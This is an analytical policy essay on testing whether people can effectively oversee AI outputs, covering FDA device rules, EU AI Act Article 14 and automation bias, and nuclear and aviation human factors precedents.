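The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, supports the two axes in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but objects to testing "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability that the software lacks. It wants makers to test specific tasks under defined conditions of use. This would help with human factors validation, which also starts from specific tasks. The Chamber also lists the degree of user reliance among the factors relevant to validation.

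It also asks the FDA not to presume that a function is riskier because its user is a patient. It argues that a tool that collects information for a future appointment is less dangerous than one that recommends changing a dose immediately. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is concerned that patients may lack the expertise to recognise an error. A user test could settle the question for a given product by showing whether patients wait for the appointment or act on what they have read.

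The Chamber's proposal for clinicians is weaker. The Chamber wants the risk assessment to consider whether there is a human reviewer and how qualified they are. But in the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, even very experienced radiologists did much worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong, so a reviewer's qualifications are poor evidence that the review works.

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing health providers focused instead on responsibility. They want technology companies to be accountable for the safety and performance of these products, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. That argument is convincing for testing before release. After release, makers can't evaluate how users rely on the products without hospitals' records, so providers would have to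 share those records even if the makers were legally responsible.

*How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) noted on November 3 that the FDA plans to develop a policy, but no draft guidance seems to have appeared by early December. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years, since the agency's main guidance on AI devices came years after its first discussion paper in 2019. Until then, generative products that count as medical devices fall under the same human factors guidance and quality-system regulation as the X-ray tool, and their makers will have to work out with FDA reviewers how to test each product with users.

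## Extending the requirement beyond medical devices

Recruiters, loan officers and benefits staff also have to judge AI output that can do serious harm when it is wrong, but medical device law does not cover the software they use. Suppose a company sells software that reads job applications and recommends which applicants to interview. If the software wrongly rejects an applicant and the recruiter accepts the recommendation, the applicant loses a chance at a job and will probably never learn why. The nearest thing the European Union has to a human factors requirement for such software is Article 14 of the AI Act, its general law on AI.

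### What Article 14 asks for

The Act's strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, and AI for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education, credit scoring and asylum. The Act calls the maker of a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*.

Under Article 14, makers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The maker can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer to take. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

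- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override its output
- stop the system safely

When software identifies people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, the Act also bars the deployer, with some exceptions, from acting on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. The benefit depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each would accept 40% of wrong matches, both accept 16% when neither influences the other, but 40% when the second follows the first.

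### Whether Article 14 requires a user test

Article 14 does not mention testing with users. The maker of a hiring tool could therefore argue that printing "People tend to trust AI too much" beside each recommendation satisfies the clause on automation bias, because the warning would enable recruiters to be aware of the bias even if none of them read it.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that makers will treat the Act's clause on automation bias as only a duty to notify. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, which would mean nothing if nobody assessed whether the measures worked. In their view, makers must take measures that make automation bias less likely.

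Article 9 of the Act supports them. It requires makers to test high-risk systems before sale against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. The testing must ensure that the systems meet the requirements in that section of the Act, including Article 14's requirement for human oversight. A maker that tests only how accurately its software ranks applicants has no evidence that a recruiter can oversee it.

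The most defensible reading is therefore that makers need some evidence about users but may choose what kind. For the hiring software, convincing evidence would probably have to involve watching recruiters use it. A much simpler check might be enough for a system whose overseer only has to press a stop button.

### What the bias clause can demand

According to Laux and Ruschemeier, Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. During drafting, the European Parliament cited experiments and called for safe design and training to overcome automation bias. The final text requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the bias.

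Awareness of automation bias is a poor target because some of the best remedies don't raise it. Recruiters who have fewer applications to read, or who record their own view before they see the software's output, may rely on the software more sensibly without knowing anything about automation bias.

The duty also falls mainly on the maker, although the deployer controls many of the causes of automation bias. The maker controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many applications a recruiter reads in a day and whether she gets into trouble for disagreeing with the software. The Act does require deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Laux and Ruschemeier think this rule can plausibly be read to include a duty to address automation bias, though it doesn't mention the bias.

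A test could help divide responsibility between the software's maker and the employer. Suppose a test finds that recruiters reverse 60% of the software's wrong rejections when they read 40 applications a day, but only 25% when they read 200. The maker could then make a limit of 40 a day a condition of use, and an employer that exceeded it would have a hard time blaming the interface.

Without such a test, a regulator would have to prove the bias afterwards. A recruiter who accepted one wrong rejection might have rejected the applicant anyway, so a single case is weak evidence. Re-enacting the work as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore expect courts to depend on psychologists who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for decisions made too fast. Such a review can show that recruiters had no time to think, but not how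 often they would have caught an error with more time.

The clause also mentions over-reliance on AI but not under-reliance. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that makers may have an incentive to encourage people to override too much, at the expense of the deployer and the people affected by the decisions. An applicant loses as much when a recruiter overrides a correct recommendation to hire them as when a recruiter accepts a mistaken recommendation to reject them. A test for compliance with Article 14 should therefore include correct outputs, to check whether people wrongly override them.

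Some products avoid Article 14 because their makers assume that people will not rely on them. Under an exception in Article 6, a system for an Annex III use may fall outside the high-risk class if, for example, it checks for deviations from earlier decisions and is not meant to influence a completed human assessment without proper review. The maker itself decides before sale whether the exception applies. One such system might tell a teacher when the grade she has just given looks unusual. If teachers in a test changed most of the flagged grades without rereading the work, the maker would struggle to defend the claim that a person properly reviews the output.

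### When the rules apply, and the state of the standards

Article 14 does not bind makers yet. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. As with medical devices, the law presumes that a maker who follows a harmonised standard complies with the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, for AI standards in 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first harmonised standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026. The rest were still in development.

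Human oversight now has its own draft standard, prEN 18229-3. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) gives the draft's publication date as August 7, 2026, with comments open until October 7. The table of contents published by DIN lists a clause on awareness of automation bias and then one headed "Testing for automation bias". The second heading goes beyond the wording of Article 14. But the testing clause takes up less than a page, so it can hardly set out a protocol as detailed as the FDA's. Its effect will depend largely on whether the final version requires tests with representative users and wrong outputs, or accepts any method the manufacturer chooses.

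A weak testing clause could last for some time. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that lets an AI standard skip the final vote after a positive enquiry and defers comments to the next version. If the oversight standard is adopted this way, critics of the testing clause may have to wait for a second edition. Outsiders also find it hard to follow the process. On November 27, 2026, EU Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to improve its transparency, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

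The international counterpart, ISO/IEC 42105, was open for comment as a draft until February 16, 2026 (DIN's *Information technology*, 2025). It offers guidance on human control and monitoring of AI for organisations of every type, according to the scope in its Serbian catalogue entry (ISS's *Information technology*, 2025). It could help a company design a test, but following it would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

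### Proposals to require evidence

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, makes the strongest proposal in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world and found that many rely on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes, although research gives little reason to think that people can. He argues that such policies can make matters worse because an agency can cite human oversight to justify adopting a faulty algorithm.

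Green would reverse the burden of proof by requiring an agency, before it adopts an algorithm, to justify using one for the decision at all and to show with empirical evidence that the planned form of human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's proposal puts the duty on the organisation that controls the workload and the staff, so the evidence can come from the people who will do the job. But Green designed it for government. A private employer has no equivalent of democratic approval, and a small one could not run a study. The standard of evidence also needs to be set carefully, because an agency allowed to cite any published experiment might rely on one in which lay people worked on an unrelated task.

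Langer and colleagues describe two ways to check compliance with Article 14. An auditor with a checklist would ask whether someone has told the overseer about automation bias and trained her adequately, and whether the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time while researchers recorded whether they noticed bad outputs, intervened when necessary and overrode the outputs they should have. Researchers could also compare several designs to find which best supports oversight.

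They suggest combining the two, for instance by running an empirical test when the checklist result is unclear. This would save money, but a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The recruiter has attended the course and the stop button works, but she still accepts nearly every recommendation. It would be safer to require a test, as for the X-ray tool, whenever the maker relies on the recruiter to prevent serious harm.

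Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the European standards should refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that makers have to keep up with it. They think testing each oversight arrangement could be the "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring it for every high-risk system. Their cheaper alternative is a checklist of known causes and remedies, verified by psychologists. This would be better than a list copied from Article 14, although a remedy that worked in one experiment may fail in another product.

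Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), published a non-binding guide to Article 14 that lists a "forced error" among the measures for awareness. The term suggests giving overseers deliberate mistakes to find, like the seeded errors in a validation test. Airport security software similarly inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags to keep screeners alert. An employer could insert fictitious applications with wrong recommendations into a recruiter's queue, since no real applicant would suffer if the recruiter missed one. This would both train the recruiter and continuously measure how well she catches errors.

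### How nuclear regulators test control rooms

One of the most demanding precedents outside medicine comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators thought a relief valve had closed because a light on their panel had gone out. This meant only that the control system had signaled the valve to close. The valve had stuck open, and the reactor was losing coolant. The NRC later required control-room designs to reflect state-of-the-art human factors principles.

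NRC staff review those designs using NUREG-0711, a guide whose third revision dates from 2012. It covers the whole design process, from analysing the operators' tasks to monitoring their performance once the plant is running. Near the end, *integrated system validation* tests whether the equipment, procedures and people work safely together by having complete crews operate the plant in a realistic simulator.

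The guide describes how to choose a fair sample of participants. The crews should resemble those who will run the plant, at both normal and minimum staffing levels. Applicants should not use members of the design organisation, participants in earlier evaluations, or crews known to be especially good.

The guide is just as strict about the scenarios, which should include equipment failures, accidents and situations in which operators have to monitor important automatic systems. It warns applicants against relying too heavily on familiar textbook accidents or on scenarios that can only turn out well. The X-ray tool passed its first test in scenarios of this last kind, because the software happened to be right on every film.

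The NRC's reviewers, unlike the FDA's, expect pass/fail criteria, which the applicant chooses before the test. The criteria can cover the plant, such as whether the reactor stays within its temperature limits, or the crew, such as whether it completes an action in time. Other measures, such as workload and situational awareness, can help explain a failure. If a crew fails a criterion, the applicant must resolve the problem before the design counts as validated. The guide also calls for a margin of error, since real crews will vary more than those in the simulator.

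The method would suit AI that a trained team supervises in a control room, such as software that runs part of a power grid. It would be excessive for most hiring software. Few companies design reactors, each project costs billions, and the operators need a licence. Thousands of companies might sell software that ranks or scores people, and their customers can assign almost anyone to oversee it. But the rules for choosing scenarios would be easy to copy.

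### The flight-crew error rule for airliners

The aviation rule is more flexible. Section 25.1302 of the US airworthiness standards for large aircraft, in force since 2013, requires the applicant to show that qualified pilots trained on the equipment can safely use it for all its intended tasks. European regulators adopted a similar rule in 2007.

The rule requires equipment to give pilots the information they need clearly and at a speed that suits the urgency of the task. The equipment must also behave predictably and let pilots intervene. As far as practicable, it must help them manage errors they can reasonably be expected to make, for instance by making them easy to notice or undo. The rule does not cover mistakes in manual flying skill or malicious or reckless acts, much as device law does not cover abnormal use.

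In its advisory material, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) accepts several kinds of evidence for cockpit controls, including similarity to an approved design, analysis, evaluations in a mock-up or simulator, and formal tests, so not every control needs a simulator test. The agency looks for more evidence when the equipment is novel, complex or closely connected to other systems. An AI law could scale its requirements in the same way.

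The results of testing with users depend heavily on the scenario, as the Boeing 737 MAX shows. Two of these aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after a faulty sensor reading led an automated system to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had tested in a simulator how pilots responded when the stabiliser moved without their command. But the National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that these tests had not simulated the sensor fault, which also set off several other alerts. The accident crews had to cope with all of this at once, and did not react as Boeing had assumed. The Board's finding concerned the hazard assessment, not section 25.1302, but any rule that lets the applicant choose the scenarios has the same weakness.

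| | US medical devices | Nuclear control rooms | Airliner flight decks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the test | The maker | The applicant | The applicant, with FAA involvement |
| On whom | At least 15 people from each user group | Complete crews like those who will run the plant | Qualified pilots with training on the equipment |
| When | On the final design | On the complete design, in a simulator | During certification |
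| Pass mark | No number; an analysis of each serious error | Criteria set in advance | No number; pilots can do every task safely |
| After a failure | Redesign and retest, or justify the residual risk | Resolve it before the design counts as validated | Change the design or find better evidence |

### The cost to small firms

A test costs about the same whether the maker has many customers or few. If it costs €60,000, a company with 1,000 customers pays €60 per customer, and one with 10 customers pays €6,000 per customer. Langer and colleagues add that empirical tests require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, which a small software company is unlikely to have.

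But a vague rule burdens small firms too. Langer and colleagues point out that uncertainty about what the law requires hurts companies without a compliance department most, and that some may not use AI at all as a result. A published protocol with ready-made cases would remove much of that uncertainty. Regulators could pay for it, as the FDA did with its model label for naloxone, and trade associations could recruit participants for several members at once.

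Exempting small firms altogether would be a mistake, because a wrong rejection does the same harm whether a large or small company sold the software. The law can instead exempt low-risk functions and let a maker rely on an earlier test of a product with the same interface and a similar pattern of errors.

### Decisions with no agreed right answer

It may be unclear which of a hiring software's recommendations are wrong. A radiologist can usually establish later whether a lung had collapsed, but there is no comparable way to establish whom an employer should have interviewed.

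Laux and Ruschemeier discuss an example in which a software maker defines unfairness as inviting one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software invites four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the selection is unfair under the maker's definition. The human overseer may still judge it fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind her to the maker's formula.

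The formula is also a poor guide with so few people. If the software gave every applicant, male or female, a 35% chance of an invitation, random variation would still break the 80% rule in one direction or the other about 70% of the time, so an overseer would often be right to ignore the signal.

Still, many errors are beyond dispute. The software might overlook a nursing licence on the second page of an application, confuse two people with the same name, or reject someone for lacking a degree that the job advertisement doesn't require. Testers can plant errors like these and count how many the recruiters catch. Even in court, where only another legal procedure can settle whether a judgment was correct, testers could check whether a judge notices that an AI summary cites a repealed law.

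For the disputed cases, the maker can measure the software's influence instead of its correctness. Suppose 60 recruiters read the same borderline application. Half see a recommendation to invite the applicant, and 24 of those 30 do so. The other half see a recommendation to reject, and only nine of the 30 invite. The difference of 50 percentage points shows how much the recommendation influences recruiters, though not which answer is right.

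An AI output's influence on human decisions can also matter legally. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a score can still count as an automated decision when the AI Act's oversight rules are followed. A bank whose loan officers nearly always follow the score might therefore have a problem under data protection law, even if all of them know what automation bias is.

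These tests cannot fully assess fairness. Recruiters could catch every overlooked licence and still miss a subtle disadvantage for older applicants. The maker should therefore state which errors the test covered and use other methods, such as statistical audits of many decisions, to check for others.

### Results that do not transfer between workplaces

In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts in psychology and computer science were asked to oversee an AI that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as concentrating on borderline grades. The workshops were meant to develop design ideas, not to measure how many errors people caught, but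 they suggest that workload and instructions can strongly affect what an overseer does.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) lists four things an effective overseer needs: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions, and the intention to do the job properly. A manufacturer's test mostly examines the overseer's knowledge of the situation. It can also show whether the override button works, but not whether an employer discourages people from pressing it. An afternoon session also can't reproduce the boredom that Sterz and colleagues expect in someone who monitors a fleet of self-driving vehicles all day.

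This is a good argument against relying on the maker's test alone, and the maker and the deployer can split the duty. The maker would test the product under stated conditions, such as a maximum number of cases per hour and a minimum amount of training. The deployer would have to meet those conditions and run a short check with its own staff, perhaps on 20 cases that the maker supplies. Article 14 already lets makers specify measures for deployers to carry out, so this division fits the Act. Even if the percentages differ between employers, a serious flaw in the interface will probably cause trouble at most of them.

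### Makers who design to the test

Companies tend to improve whatever regulators measure. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and ran the engine more cleanly during them. A maker of hiring software could similarly show extra warnings during an evaluation, or train participants on the kinds of error it knew the evaluation would include.

Designing to the test does no harm if the test closely resembles the work. A maker that passes by helping recruiters notice overlooked licences has also helped real applicants. Problems arise when the test is predictable or narrow. An independent body could reduce them by choosing the test cases after the maker has fixed the design, keeping the cases secret and replacing them regularly. Later checks at the deployer would reveal a product that performs well only when an evaluator is present.

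### The choices in drafting a rule

Anyone who writes a testing duty has to decide who tests, on whom, when, against what pass mark, and what follows failure.

For most Annex III uses, the AI Act lets makers assess their own compliance. If the maker also runs the user test, the product could go on sale before anyone else sees the result. Hiring an independent laboratory for every product would be safer but slow and expensive. A reasonable compromise is for the maker to run the sessions with cases chosen by someone else and file the results where regulators can inspect them.

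The FDA's rules for choosing participants would carry over with few changes. For hiring software, a shop manager who recruits twice a year and a professional recruiter would count as separate user groups. The law should exclude from the tests the maker's staff and any customers chosen for their enthusiasm about the product.

A drafter could require a full test before sale and a smaller one at the first few deployers after some months of use. For updates, the drafter could borrow the conditional user test from the X-ray tool's change control plan.

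The pass mark is the hardest choice. As with medical devices, one figure can't suit every product, so the regulator could set, for each use, a minimum share of undisputed errors that people must catch and a maximum share of correct outputs that they may reject. Few fields outside medicine have the data to do this yet. Makers could report results in a common format for a year or two, and the regulator could then base these limits on what good products achieve. The law should set a deadline for the limits, or the reporting could become one more information mandate.

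The consequences of failing the test will determine how seriously makers take the other requirements. As with medical devices, the first step can be a redesign and another test. Regulators could also allow a product on the market with restrictions, such as a lower caseload or a second reviewer. They will have to decide whether an applicant can use a bad test result in court, because a company that expects this may test as little as the law allows. One solution is to bar the use of results from early design work in court but allow those from the final test.

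If no redesign helps, the maker should have to either show that the software is acceptable even when no one catches its mistakes or stop selling it for that use.
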